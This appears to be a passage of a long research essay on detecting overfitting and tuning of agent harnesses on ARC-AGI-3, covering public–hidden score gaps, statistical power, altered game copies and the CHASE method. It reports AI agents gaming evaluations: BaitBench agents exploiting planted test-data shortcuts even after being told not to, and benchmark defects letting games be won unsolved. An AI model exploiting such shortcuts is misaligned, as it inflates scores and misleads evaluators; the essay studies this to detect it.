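In tr87, a game about matching symbols, GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols when it could change only its notes. It spent more than 1,300 actions trying combinations on the second level and never solved it. When it could write tools, it wrote a small program that read the exact pixels and recognised symbols that had been rotated or reflected. It then won the whole game in 256 actions.

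Several of the tools Terra wrote work only on a single level of tr87. If a developer had put them into the harness beforehand, that would have been explicit tuning. Writing them during the game is a legitimate part of playing, because the agent had to discover what it needed and its actions counted against its score. On a hidden game, it would start without these tools and have to write others.

Wang and colleagues say they aimed here to do well on each individual game, not to find a harness that transfers. The rise from 43.3 to 77.5 therefore doesn't contradict their flat result on Terminal-Bench. The rise measures how much an agent gains by adapting to a game during the test, while the Terminal-Bench split measures whether changes made before the test help with new tasks.

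Developers need to report these two things separately because a single score can mix them. If a developer saved all the tools from the 25 games and ran the same games again, the public score would probably rise well above 77.5, but most of the saved tools would be useless on hidden games. Readers can tell them apart only if the developer states what the harness contained at the start of each game and whether anything carried over from earlier games.

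Adapting during the test also doesn't rule out earlier tuning. People designed VISTA and the instructions for writing tools when the public games were already available, so the starting files may suit those games. Such tuning would affect the score of 77.5 more than the gain of 34 points, since the fixed version shares most of the design.

A gain from adaptation also depends on the feedback the agent receives. In ARC-AGI-3, the games provide this feedback, including the hidden ones. When Wang and colleagues let agents adapt to individual Terminal-Bench tasks, the average success rate rose from 67.6% to 75.5%, but the agents learned after each attempt whether they had passed the benchmark's tests. On one task, after an attempt produced the wrong token count for a dataset, an agent used this feedback to record exactly how to count the tokens. Someone who needs the tokens in a new dataset counted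 usually has no test containing the correct answer.

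## What does a gap between public and hidden games prove?

A harness that scores 80 on the public games and 60 on the hidden ones may be overfitted, but an untuned harness could show the same gap if the hidden games were harder. Most of the accuracy drop that Recht and colleagues measured on ImageNet came from harder photographs, and ARC-AGI-3's public and hidden games differ by design.

### What can cause a gap

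At least six things can make a harness score higher on one set of games than on another:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Tuning of the harness | A memory rule suits the public games that its developer studied |
| Exposure of the model | The model saw recordings of the public games in training |
| Difficulty | The hidden games need longer plans |
| Mechanics | The harness is good at mazes, and more of the public games contain them |
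| Test conditions | The hidden run has a lower spending limit |
| Chance | The hidden set happens to include several games that this harness handles badly |

A gap can come from test conditions, which are easy to overlook. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system for the previous ARC benchmark, which consists of still puzzles instead of games. The system solved 76.11% of the public tasks and 72.9% of the semi-private ones. Land suggests three reasons for the gap. One is an ordinary loss on unfamiliar tasks. The other two are test conditions. OpenAI's API mode without data retention turned off the model's tools, and the API was unstable at the time, so many requests failed. Chance could also explain the whole gap, because a score of 76% on the 120 public tasks has a standard error of about 4 points.

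Even when a gap comes entirely from a harness's fit to the public games, it does not show how the harness came to fit them. If Ana tunes a harness on the public games and Ben writes an identical one without tuning, the two harnesses have the same expected gap.

### Which games are harder?

The ARC Prize Foundation has given opposite accounts of whether the public or hidden games are harder. In its April 2026 paper, it described the hidden games as "significantly more difficult for both humans and AI". In June, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the semi-private ones, and the foundation explained the difference by saying that it had designed the public games to be easier, in a thread that szatkus (2026) shared in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, the foundation's testing policy described the public games as harder than the semi-private ones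 and told readers to expect higher scores on the semi-private games. The policy gives no reason for the change, and the foundation does not appear to have explained it elsewhere.

The published scores with the official harness fit the earlier view better:

| Model | Public games | Semi-private games | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | 1.4% | 3.5 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 7.8% | 5.5 points |

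Harness tuning is unlikely to have caused this gap, because the official harness is deliberately minimal. Exposure to the public games in training is also unlikely to explain much of it, since only three of the games were public before the launch and both models' training data end before then.

But these gaps could be due to chance. With an average of 13.3%, game scores would vary most if a few were perfect and the rest were zero. In that case, the standard error would be about 8 points for Sol's gap and about 5 points for Opus 4.8's. The real standard errors are probably smaller, but nobody outside the ARC Prize Foundation can calculate them because it publishes results for individual games only for the public set. The two models also played the same games, so a lucky choice of public games would have helped both.

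How hard a game is may depend on who is playing. ARC Prize reports that only six of the twelve people who tried the public game tr87 finished it, while all ten who tried r11l did. Yet in a June thread, it described tr87 as one of the games on which most models make progress, though Opus 4.8 made none. A set of games that is easier for people can therefore be harder for models, and the same can happen between two models.

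RHAE's human baseline already corrects for some of the difficulty, so the remaining question is how much harder each set is for models than for people. OpenAI estimates from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A similar estimate for the hidden games would help, but the foundation has released human replays only for the public games.

The foundation may have changed its view after testing stronger models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%. If such models usually did slightly worse on the public games, the foundation would have had a reason to call those games harder. This is only a guess, because the page does not list public scores.

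### The foundation's agreement bands

Before it accepts a new verified score from an outside developer, the foundation checks that the public and semi-private results roughly agree. Its limits differ by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Set that the foundation considers harder | Largest accepted difference |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Semi-private | 10 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Neither, or only slightly | 3 points |
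| ARC-AGI-3 | Public | 15 points |

Land's gap of 3.2 points would be just outside the limit for ARC-AGI-2, but the foundation verified that result in February 2026, when it may have used a different limit.

The foundation expects one set to give higher scores than the other on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3, but it allows the same difference in either direction. This weakens the check on ARC-AGI-3. Suppose an untuned harness would score 60 on the public games and 70 on the semi-private ones. Its developer could tune it until the public score reached 85 while the semi-private score stayed at 70. A check that allowed a 15-point difference would miss these 25 points of inflation.

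The foundation also tracks how the gap between scores on the two sets changes over time. According to its policy, a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private games have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them. A small gap therefore doesn't rule out either problem, since a system exposed to both sets could do equally well on both.

This warning holds only if public scores start out higher. If the semi-private games are easier, as the same policy states, a leak would widen the gap. For example, if a model scores 60 on the public games and 70 on the semi-private ones, a leak that raises the semi-private score to 80 doubles the gap from 10 points to 20.

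The gap may also narrow because models improve. If a model scores 99% on the semi-private games, its public score can be at most one point higher. The gap was therefore a much less useful warning sign for the leading models by the end of 2026 than in the spring.

### Subtracting the base harness

A better measure uses the base harness to estimate how large the gap would be without the developer's changes. It requires four scores, all from the same model under the same conditions. Here is an invented example:

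| | Public games | Hidden games | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base harness | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Developed harness | 70 | 48 | 22 |
| Gain | 40 | 28 | 12 |

The developed harness has a gap of 22 points, but the base harness already had a gap of 10. The changes added 12 points to the gap, which is also the difference between the two gains:

difference in differences = gain on public games − gain on hidden games

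Economists often use this kind of estimate to study the effects of a new policy. It cancels anything that raises both harnesses' public scores by the same number of points. For example, the estimate doesn't change if the public games are 10 points easier for both harnesses, or if the model remembers some public games and this helps both harnesses equally.

Anything that helps one harness more than the other still affects the estimate. A path-finding tool adds more points where there are more mazes, whether or not its developer chose it for that reason. If a model has partly memorized a game, that might help it only in a harness that lets it take notes. But a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark raises the gains on both public and hidden games, so the estimate would not reveal it.

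### Floors and ceilings

The subtraction can go wrong when scores are close to 0 or 100. At launch, every model the foundation tested scored 0.5% or less on the semi-private games. Suppose a model scores 0 on both sets with the base harness, and a new, completely general harness raises it to 50 on the public games and 35 on the hidden ones because the public games are easier. The difference in differences is 15 points, all due to difficulty. The base harness scores didn't show this difference in difficulty because the model failed at everything.

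A ceiling on scores causes a similar error. If the base harness scores 40 on the public games and 60 on the hidden ones, a harness that solves every game gains 60 and 40 points respectively. The estimate is then 20 points, even though the harness is perfect on both sets. If the base scores were reversed, the estimate would be −20, which could hide real tuning on the way to a perfect score.

One partial remedy is to compare log-odds instead of percentage points. The log-odds of a score p, written as a fraction, are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the same change in log-odds is fewer percentage points near 0% or 100% than near 50%. OpenAI's two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's public score from 13.3% to 38.3%, a rise of 1.40 in log-odds. The same rise in log-odds would take its semi-private score from 7.8% to about 25.5%, a gain of about 18 points compared with 25 on the public games. The difference in differences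 would then be about 7 points, even though the settings had helped equally on the log-odds scale.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) uses log-odds for a related reason. Common statistical approximations are especially misleading when agents solve almost all or almost none of the tasks. But a general improvement may not move every score by the same log-odds, and log-odds are undefined for scores of exactly 0 or 100. It is safer to choose a model and a base harness that score somewhere in the middle on both sets.

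### The missing scores

No developed ARC-AGI-3 harness appears to have all four scores in print:

| Harness and model | Base, public | Developed, public | Base, semi-private | Developed, semi-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 38.3 | 7.8 | missing |
| Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3 | 96.7 | 7.8 | missing |
| AVO, Claude Opus 5 | missing | 100 | 30.2 | missing |
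| Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | missing | missing | 62.7 | 98.6 |

Each of the first two rows is missing one test. If the two settings raised Sol's semi-private score to 32.8, the gain would match the 25 points gained on the public games. Schema would have to score 91.2 to match its public gain.

ARC Prize's page on Opus 5 shows which public games the model won with the official harness, but not its average score on them. NVIDIA's headline comparison for AVO is between 30% and 100%. That 70-point difference is the sum of AVO's gain on the semi-private games and its public-hidden gap, both of which are unknown. If AVO scored 90% on the semi-private games, the gain would be 60 points and the gap 10. If it scored 50%, the gain would be 20 points and the gap 50.

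Many news reports about Astra mixed up conditions in another way, by comparing its 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness to Sol's 7.8% with the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and says the site's own coverage had made the same comparison. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness.

The ARC Prize Foundation probably has all four scores for Astra, because it compares the speed of the two harnesses using runs on both public and semi-private games. However, its post gives only the semi-private scores. Publishing the public scores would help settle which set is harder. They would be less useful for estimating tuning, because the Provider Adapter scores are so close to the ceiling.

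Developers of community harnesses cannot supply the missing semi-private scores themselves, because they need the foundation to run those tests.

### How large must a gap be?

Even with every score available, chance would hide most moderate amounts of tuning. Game scores had a standard deviation of about 35 points in the Claude Code run used earlier. If the hidden games vary as much, the gap between averages over 25 public and 55 semi-private games has a standard error of

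35 × √(1/25 + 1/55) ≈ 8.4 points

A conventional test treats a gap as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing this test, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 24 points. Smaller gaps usually go unnoticed:

| True gap | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 9% |
| 10 points | 22% |
| 15 points | 43% |
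| 24 points | 81% |
| 30 points | 94% |

As calculated earlier, picking the best of 100 equally good variants would inflate the public score by about 13 points if their game scores had a correlation of 0.46. A single test on the semi-private games would detect that gap about a third of the time.

The foundation's 15-point band has the same problem. If the two sets were equally hard, about 8% of untuned harnesses would fall outside the band by chance, while half of the harnesses with 15 points of inflation would pass.

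Adding hidden games helps only a little, because there are only 25 public ones. Using all 110 hidden games would reduce the smallest detectable gap from 24 to 22 points, and an unlimited supply would reduce it to 20. Averaging many runs of every game would also reduce it to about 20 points, if runs vary as much as Lehmann and Vahdati found.

The difference in differences removes some bias, but it can be as noisy as the simple gap. Its precision depends on how strongly the two harnesses' scores correlate across games. At a correlation of 0.46, the smallest detectable difference is about 25 points, slightly larger than for the simple gap. At 0.9, it would fall to about 11, but that would require very similar harnesses and probably several runs of each per game. The method therefore works best for testing one new rule at a time and is less precise for a harness that works quite differently from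 the base.

### When the public score is nearly perfect

A near-perfect public score makes tuning easier to detect, because almost all the games then have similar scores and less of the gap can be chance. Suppose a harness wins all 25 public games and loses 8 of the 55 semi-private ones. If the losses had fallen at random among the 80 games, the chance that all eight would be in the semi-private set is

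(55/80) × (54/79) × … × (48/73) ≈ 4.2%

Eight losses would therefore be fairly good evidence of something other than chance. This test checks only for worse results on the hidden games. If a harness always wins on the public set, the true gap must be about 18 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the harness wins only half of the public games, the gap must be almost 30 points.

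The public scores alone can make the comparison look more precise than it is. If 25 games all score between 95 and 100, their standard deviation is small, but a harness that wins 90% of all games still has a 7% chance of winning 25 in a row. Two or three losses on the semi-private games would therefore be weak evidence of overfitting.

The meaning of a drop in score depends partly on the disputed question of which games are harder. If the public games are harder, a harness that wins all of them should have little trouble with the hidden ones, so difficulty could not explain a large drop. That would leave tuning, exposure, different mechanics or test conditions. If the hidden games are harder, a drop would be much less surprising. AVO, Tycho and ARC-AGI-Arcade all have perfect public scores, so a semi-private run of any of them would be informative, especially if the score were low.

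### A test with known shortcuts

Hidden data reveal overfitting best when they differ from the public data in only one known way. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks designed this way, in which AI agents had to build a model that predicts values in a table. The researchers planted a shortcut in each task's public test data and left it out of the hidden data.

In the first task, many rows came from the same source, such as one user or device, so an agent could look up that source's earlier values instead of predicting new ones. In the second, rows in the public test had near-copies in the training data with identical answers. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so any public test score above 50% that wasn't due to chance had to come from fitting those particular labels.

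Seven agents worked on the tasks, and two language models judged that 57.1% of the final solutions exploited a shortcut. Adding a rule against shortcuts to the instructions reduced the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

| Measure | Judged to exploit a shortcut | Median gap | Worse on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | 25.0 points | 96.3% |
| Accuracy | No | 0.5 points | 69.4% |
| Prediction error | Yes | 1.005 | 100.0% |
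| Prediction error | No | 0.012 | 72.4% |

About 70% of the solutions judged honest also did at least slightly worse on the held-out data. The size of the gap distinguished these solutions from the others much better than its direction did. But the judges had seen the held-out scores, so a large gap could have influenced their decision. Prasad and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a check that the labels make sense, not as independent proof that the judges were right.

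BaitBench's typical gap of 25 points in accuracy is about the smallest that a comparison on ARC-AGI-3 could reliably detect. The agents it tested were exploiting strong shortcuts, and most of them showed in their transcripts that they had recognised the problem. A harness developer who keeps a few lucky memory rules would probably produce a much smaller gap. BaitBench's larger datasets contained 10,000 or 100,000 rows, so chance affected those results much less than it would with 25 games.

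### Would more games solve the problem?

A Stanford-led study by Hardy and colleagues examined when adding tasks makes an agent leaderboard more reliable. They analysed 22 benchmarks and estimated how much of the variation in results came from the models, the harnesses, the tasks and particular combinations of these. Their reliability scale runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a ranking contains no error.

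On the nine benchmarks studied most closely, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each consisting of one model in one harness, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models alone. Some models do much better in one harness than in another, and each of these benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses.

More tasks cannot remove that uncertainty. With unlimited tasks, the reliability of a model ranking approaches

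M / (M + C/h)

where M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, C is the variance due to particular combinations of model and harness, and h is the number of harnesses. If M and C are equal and there are two harnesses, reliability can never exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2), or about 0.67. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it only from 0.148 to 0.153. The largest improvement on any of the nine benchmarks was about 0.10.

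The same reasoning applies to whether a harness is good in general. If its developer tests it with only one model, adding more games will make the estimate for that model more precise but will not show whether the harness helps other models. The developer would learn more by also testing it with other models.

The high reliability of complete systems does not rule out tuning, either. Hardy and colleagues estimate error from how much results vary among the tasks they have. If a developer had tuned a harness to those tasks and improved its results on most of them, the improvement would count as a real advantage in their analysis. Adding more public games would not fix this, because the developer could study those too.

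Hardy and colleagues recommend testing on different kinds of tasks if the aim is to rank models across many kinds. Using nine benchmarks instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. If developers present a harness as general-purpose, a few hidden tasks from several other fields could therefore be more useful than another fifty puzzle games.

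## Can altered versions of the public games expose tuning?

Most developers cannot run their harnesses on the hidden games, but they can copy the public games and change details that should not matter. If a harness plays well only when walls are grey and the first key moves the player up, it should do worse in a copy with other colours and keys. Both versions have the same levels and solutions, so a tester doesn't have to ask whether one is harder, as they would when comparing the public games with the hidden ones.

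Altered copies can also reveal some kinds of overfitting that hidden games don't. Zhu and colleagues developed a method for finding this overfitting in harnesses that an AI revises automatically.

### Shortcuts that hidden tasks share

A harness might use a task-specific shortcut, such as recognising the ID of one question and opening the document that contains its answer. This shortcut is useless on new tasks, so a holdout exposes it. A benchmark-wide shortcut relies on the format that all the tasks share, so it raises public and hidden scores alike and a holdout doesn't reveal it.

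Zhu and colleagues give an example from OfficeQA, a benchmark of 246 questions about old US Treasury Bulletins. About 58% of the questions mention a scale such as thousands or millions, so an agent often has to find a table's unit. In this collection, 95% of the lines that state a unit come directly before a table. A harness could be written so that the model looks for units only in the line above a table. That would work on hidden questions too, but fail on documents that print the unit below the table.

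Fitting a harness to a format is often legitimate. The researchers call it a shortcut only if the harness relies on something that solving the task does not require. In a multiple-choice test, writing "Answer: C" so the scoring program can read it is ordinary adaptation, but choosing C because the right answer is often in that position is a shortcut. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding agent may learn how a project runs its tests, but it should not read later versions of the project that already contain the fix. Some copies of the benchmark left those versions accessible. An organiser can remove these two shortcuts by shuffling the options and deleting the later versions.

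*Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that a defect in one local version of ARC-AGI-3's software made it possible to win 18 of the 25 public games without solving them. A harness that exploited the defect might also have won hidden games running on the same version.

### How much of the gain survives?

The test compares the developed harness with the base harness on both versions of the tasks:

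gain lost = gain on the original tasks − gain on the altered tasks

Suppose the base harness scores 30 on the public games and the developed harness scores 70. On recoloured copies, they score 28 and 58. The gain falls from 40 points to 30, so 10 points depended on the original colours. The base harness also lost 2 points, perhaps because the model works better with the original colours. Comparing gains rather than raw scores keeps this loss from counting against the developer.

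### Searching for damaging changes

Nobody can list every regularity that a harness might exploit. Zhu and colleagues' method, CHASE, therefore uses a second AI agent to look for them after each revision:

1. The Proposer edits the harness to raise its score on one set of tasks.
2. The Challenger studies the new harness and suggests eight changes to the format that might erase its gain.
3. A program rejects invalid changes. The questions, answers, available information, tools and scoring must stay the same. A change also has to follow one rule for all tasks and be exactly repeatable.
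4. The system tries up to two of the remaining changes on a second set of tasks, then tests the more damaging one on fresh tasks.
5. If the harness again loses enough of its gain, the change enters an archive. Later harnesses may lose no more than 5 points of gain under any change in the archive.

At the end, the system chooses the highest-scoring harness that stays within this limit and tests it once on tasks that neither agent has used.

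Step 4 needs fresh tasks because luck can mislead the Challenger, just as it can mislead a harness developer. In one OfficeQA round, a change reduced the harness's gain by 10.2 points on the questions used to find the change but by only 4.2 points on fresh ones, so the change did not enter the archive.

In an earlier OfficeQA round, the Proposer's first harness beat the initial one by 8.2 points on 49 questions. To test whether it relied on the usual position of units and notes, the Challenger proposed labelling retrieved text as material that comes before a table. The program that made this change only moved the text into a differently named field of the search results. The words and their order stayed the same, but the Proposer's harness scored 5.1 points below the initial one.

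The Challenger's explanation was probably wrong, though. When Zhu and colleagues also moved the units and notes to a new place, the harness's score did not change further. The harness seems to have been sensitive to how the search results were packaged, and the researchers don't know why.

A harness also passed the archive limit even though its entire gain disappeared in the altered format. In the third round, the Proposer's best candidate gained 4.1 points in the original format and none in the altered one. It passed because the 4.1-point loss was below the limit of 5. On 76 unused questions, it gained 0.9 points in the original format and 3.5 in the altered one, but both gains could be due to chance.

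### Results on code and ledgers

Zhu and colleagues compared CHASE with a shortened version of HarnessEvolve, which filters edits with a separate checking model. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of hard programming tasks, the altered format put markers around the problem description and reversed the order of the fields in each command's output. On Syn-Ledger, a synthetic benchmark of accounting questions, the researchers had planted five shortcuts and could remove them all.

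| Benchmark and harness | Original score | Altered score | Original gain | Altered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, initial | 56.19% | 57.14% | – | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro, HarnessEvolve | 64.76% | 60.95% | 8.57 | 3.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, CHASE | 67.62% | 67.62% | 11.43 | 10.48 |
| Syn-Ledger, initial | 81.89% | 15.22% | – | – |
| Syn-Ledger, HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% | 11.70 | 3.04 |
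| Syn-Ledger, CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% | 5.29 | 23.08 |

The SWE-Bench Pro result is weak evidence because each score comes from only 105 attempts, five on each of 21 tasks. HarnessEvolve's lead over the initial harness fell from nine successful attempts to four. The differences between CHASE and HarnessEvolve could also be due to chance. During development, the same format change had raised a harness's gain by 16 points on one set of ten tasks and lowered it by 16 on another. CHASE's final harness also had an advantage, because its developer agent had worked with the altered format and HarnessEvolve had not been exposed to it.

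Syn-Ledger, which has 208 test tasks, gives clearer results. Each question comes with twelve documents, two of which contain the necessary figures. In the original version, those two tend to have short filenames, appear early in search results and show the relevant record near the top. The altered version balances these features, so they no longer help the agent tell the right documents from the others. HarnessEvolve's harness scored highest on the original version but lost most of its lead over the initial harness on the altered one.

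CHASE's score dropped from 87% to 38% on the altered version, and the initial harness's score also fell, by 67 points. A tester must run the initial harness again because, without that comparison, CHASE's drop would look like severe overfitting. Some of the drop is due to difficulty, since an alteration can preserve every answer and still make the task harder. In this altered version, the relevant record in one of the two documents is always further down, and the agent can open files only six times.

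### What the guarantee requires

Zhu and colleagues prove that the archive can limit how much gain a harness would lose if all the shortcuts disappeared. In the simplest case, one archived change removes every shortcut by itself. Then, with 95% confidence, this loss is at most the largest loss measured on the final test tasks plus

√( 8 ln(40m) / n )

where m is the number of formats in the archive, including the original, and n is the number of final test tasks. With two formats and the 21 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the added margin is 129 points, which is more than the whole scale. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 14,000 tasks.

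If removing all the shortcuts takes a combination of archived changes, the bound becomes weaker. If no combination is enough, this result gives no bound. The tasks must also be a random sample, and the harness and archive must be final before anyone looks at the test tasks. Another result gives a condition for stopping the search, but it assumes the Challenger has found the most damaging valid change on its tasks. An AI that suggests eight changes per round cannot ensure this.

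The researchers also caution that a lost gain shows only that the harness is sensitive to the change. Whether that is a fault depends on what the harness can rely on in use. If a tool's documentation specifies a field name, a harness may reasonably look for it. Similarly, ARC-AGI-3 specifies that a frame contains a 64 by 64 grid of numbers from 0 to 15. Replacing the numbers with letters might crash a harness, but the crash would not show whether the harness was tuned to the public games.

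### Altering a puzzle game

Nobody appears to have published such a test for ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. One way to build it is to put a small program between the game and the harness. The program changes each frame before the harness receives it and translates the agent's actions before they reach the game. The game's code stays the same, so its rules do too.

| Change | Shortcut it could break | Check that the puzzle is the same |
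|---|---|---|
| Swap the colours | A rule that a certain colour marks the player or a wall | Reversing the swap restores every frame exactly |
| Mirror or rotate the board | A rule that the goal is usually on the right or the move counter at the bottom | A recorded win still works after its directions and clicks are converted |
| Relabel the keys | An assumption that the first key moves the player up | A recorded win still works with the new labels and the same number of actions |
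| Change how frames are encoded | Code that depends on an undocumented detail, such as the order of data fields | A decoder recovers all 4,096 cells, and the base harness plays about as well as before |

The ARC Prize Foundation already uses two checks that would work on altered copies of the games. It replays recorded games to confirm that they end the same way, and it maps the states that a player can reach in a level. An altered copy's map should have the same connections as the original's. For example, random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, and recolouring the board should not change that rate.

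### Colours

Recolouring is the safest change for most games. The foundation's designers avoid cultural conventions such as green meaning "go", so people should not need particular colours to understand a game. There are about 21 trillion ways to rearrange 16 colours, so a tester can pick one at random after the developer has finished the harness. If the model receives pictures, the tester should still check that objects remain easy to see.

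Colours may matter to some models, since the ARC Prize Foundation saw Gemini 3 Deep Think use ARC's number-to-colour code without being told it. This doesn't show whether familiarity with the code raised the model's score, but running the same tasks with the numbers shuffled would help measure that.

Running the same test on two harnesses would show whether the developed one loses more than the other when the colours change. If familiarity with the original colours helps both equally, it cancels out in the comparison. Any remaining loss would come from the developed harness itself, or from its making better use of the model's memory.

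### Directions and keys

Turning the board is riskier because the foundation expects players to understand basic physics, including gravity. If blocks fall down the screen in the original game, a quarter turn makes them fall sideways, which could confuse a player who has never seen the game. Mirroring the board left to right avoids this problem. If the tester also swaps the left and right keys, each key still moves the player in the direction it names.

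Relabelling the keys deliberately breaks the link between each key and its usual effect. Banwait describes the first four actions as moves in the four directions, so a harness can save exploration by telling the model this in advance. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses the same description of the action conventions for every game. If a tester relabelled the keys but left such a description in place, the agent would have false instructions, and the resulting drop in score would partly measure how well it recovers from them.

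Even an untuned agent may need extra moves to learn the new keys. Suppose people finish the first level in 10 moves, and the agent now takes 14 instead of 10. Its score for that level would drop from 100% to (10/14)², or 51%. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/21, so the game score would fall by about 2.3 points. If both harnesses need the same extra moves, most of this drop cancels out when their scores are compared.

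### Encoding

How a frame is encoded can matter more than anything else in the harness. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in several forms. With the raw grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and still failed. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, and in 6 when it also had a description of the board and could run code. These were single trials, but the differences are large.

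A tester who switched from pictures to numbers would therefore be testing the model's ability to read images as well as the harness. Small changes, such as reordering named data fields, are safer. Where the tester makes the change also matters, because some harnesses convert every frame into their own list of objects, and the new encoding may never reach the model. In that case, a stable score correctly shows that the harness doesn't depend on the encoding.

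### What tests on other ARC puzzles have found

Researchers have altered the older ARC benchmarks, whose puzzles are still images. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) lists several of these altered versions, including AugARC, which rotates existing puzzles, and RE-ARC, which generates new examples that follow the same rules.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, show how a model can depend on colour numbers. They gave models simpler ARC-style puzzles and asked for the rule behind each answer. One task was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test. The numbers were only labels, so shuffling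 them could make such a rule fail even on the examples.

Beger and colleagues also measured the effect of switching from text to pictures. At the same reasoning effort, OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles as text but only 5.6% as images, where it often misjudged the size of the grid. These experiments tested models and did not compare harnesses, so they show that superficial changes can matter but not how much of a harness's gain would survive such changes.

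*DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text games that use short strings instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the semi-private games at launch, cleared every level of all five. The researchers could not reproduce the rules exactly because some puzzles are spatial. A rebuilt game can therefore differ so much from the original that comparing scores on the two reveals little about tuning.

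### How small a loss could the test detect?

Altered copies give a less noisy comparison than hidden games because the same 25 games appear on both sides. Differences between the games in each set no longer affect the result, so most of the noise comes from variation between runs. Lehmann and Vahdati's measurements imply a standard deviation of about 3.6 points for one run of 25 games. The gain lost combines four such scores, so its standard error is about 7 points. With one run for each score, a true loss would have to be about 20 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

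More runs help much more here than in a comparison with hidden games. Ten runs of each harness on each version would reduce the smallest detectable loss to about 6 points. But for a harness that costs as much as DreamTeam, $18,000 per run, its half of the test would take 20 runs and cost $360,000.

An agent can also become less efficient on altered copies while still scoring near 100. Zeng and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 in Schema used 57% as many actions as the human baseline across all 183 levels. If that ratio were the same on every level, the agent could take 1.75 times as many actions on altered copies and still score 100. Testers should therefore compare action counts as well as scores.

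### Tuning that survives every change

These tests can miss the most important kind of implicit tuning. The memory rule described earlier, for example, tells the agent to write a note whenever more than fifty cells change. Recolouring the board, turning it or relabelling the keys does not change how many cells a door or switch redraws. If the rule fits the mechanics of the 25 public games, it will work just as well on every altered copy and may still fail on a hidden game with different mechanics.

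The same applies to advice that most games have a timer, or to a planning method that suits mazes. Knowledge of mechanics can fail on new games even when knowledge of geometry carries over, as it did for Banwait's agent. On 23 games not used to develop its perception system, the system reconstructed every grid correctly, but its guesses about what objects do were right only 6% to 50% of the time. Shapes and distances mean the same thing in every game, while a small square could be the player in one and a switch in another. Banwait therefore has the agent test each such guess with a single move.

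A large drop in score on altered copies is good evidence that a harness depends on details of the public games or their format, provided the copies are equally hard. A small drop rules out only the dependencies that the changes would have broken. Hiding a game's name, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* did, is an even weaker test because the game still looks and behaves the same.

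### Writing new games

Testing for tuning to mechanics requires games with new mechanics. An easier intermediate step is to write new levels for the public games. Stored solutions and advice about particular layouts wouldn't help on new levels, but a harness fitted to the games' rules would keep its advantage.

Making entirely new games that meet the ARC Prize Foundation's standards is expensive. The foundation treats two games as probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. At least two of each game's ten human testers must also finish it. The foundation paid participants $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game they solved. If each of its 486 participants came once, the session fees alone were $56,000 to $68,000, or about $410 to $500 for each of the 135 finished games. These figures don't include the cost of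 the designers' work.

AI can reduce the work of writing games, as *Continual-ARC* showed with 28 new ones. But automatic generation can change a puzzle in ways its designers did not intend. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes an ARC puzzle with three columns in which the position of a grey cell determines the colour of its row. RE-ARC's generator produces wider grids and divides them into three regions. This fits the original examples, but a solver would have little reason to infer it from them. Another generator, ARC-GEN, keeps the three columns.

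Even puzzles written by hand can be hard to match in difficulty. *PotARCin* introduced 50 new puzzles and asked models to use each rule in five ways, such as writing it as a program and repairing a faulty example. The models succeeded in all five on 21% to 58% of the old puzzles but only 1% to 8% of the new ones. Familiarity with the old puzzles may explain some of this drop, but the paper also estimates that the new puzzles were harder, and only members of the research team checked them.

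To measure how much of a public gain is lost on new games, a tester needs new games that match the public ones in difficulty. Matching matters less for finding out whether a harness helps on new games at all. A tester can check that by running the developed and base harnesses on the same new games, as long as the games are neither so easy nor so hard that both harnesses score nearly the same. With 25 new games, a standard deviation of 35 points and a correlation of 0.46 between the harnesses' scores, the measured gain would have a standard error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to detect a 20-point gain about 80% of the time, but a three-point gain from one memory rule would be too small to distinguish from noise.

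## Can the record of development reveal tuning?

No test of the finished files can separate Ana's tuned harness from Ben's identical one, but a record of how they worked could.

### What to write down

A useful record has four parts:

| What the developer records | What a reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the harness | Run earlier versions on new games and see when the gains stopped carrying over |
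| Every run on the public games, with a score for each game | Count the variants and correct the winner's score |
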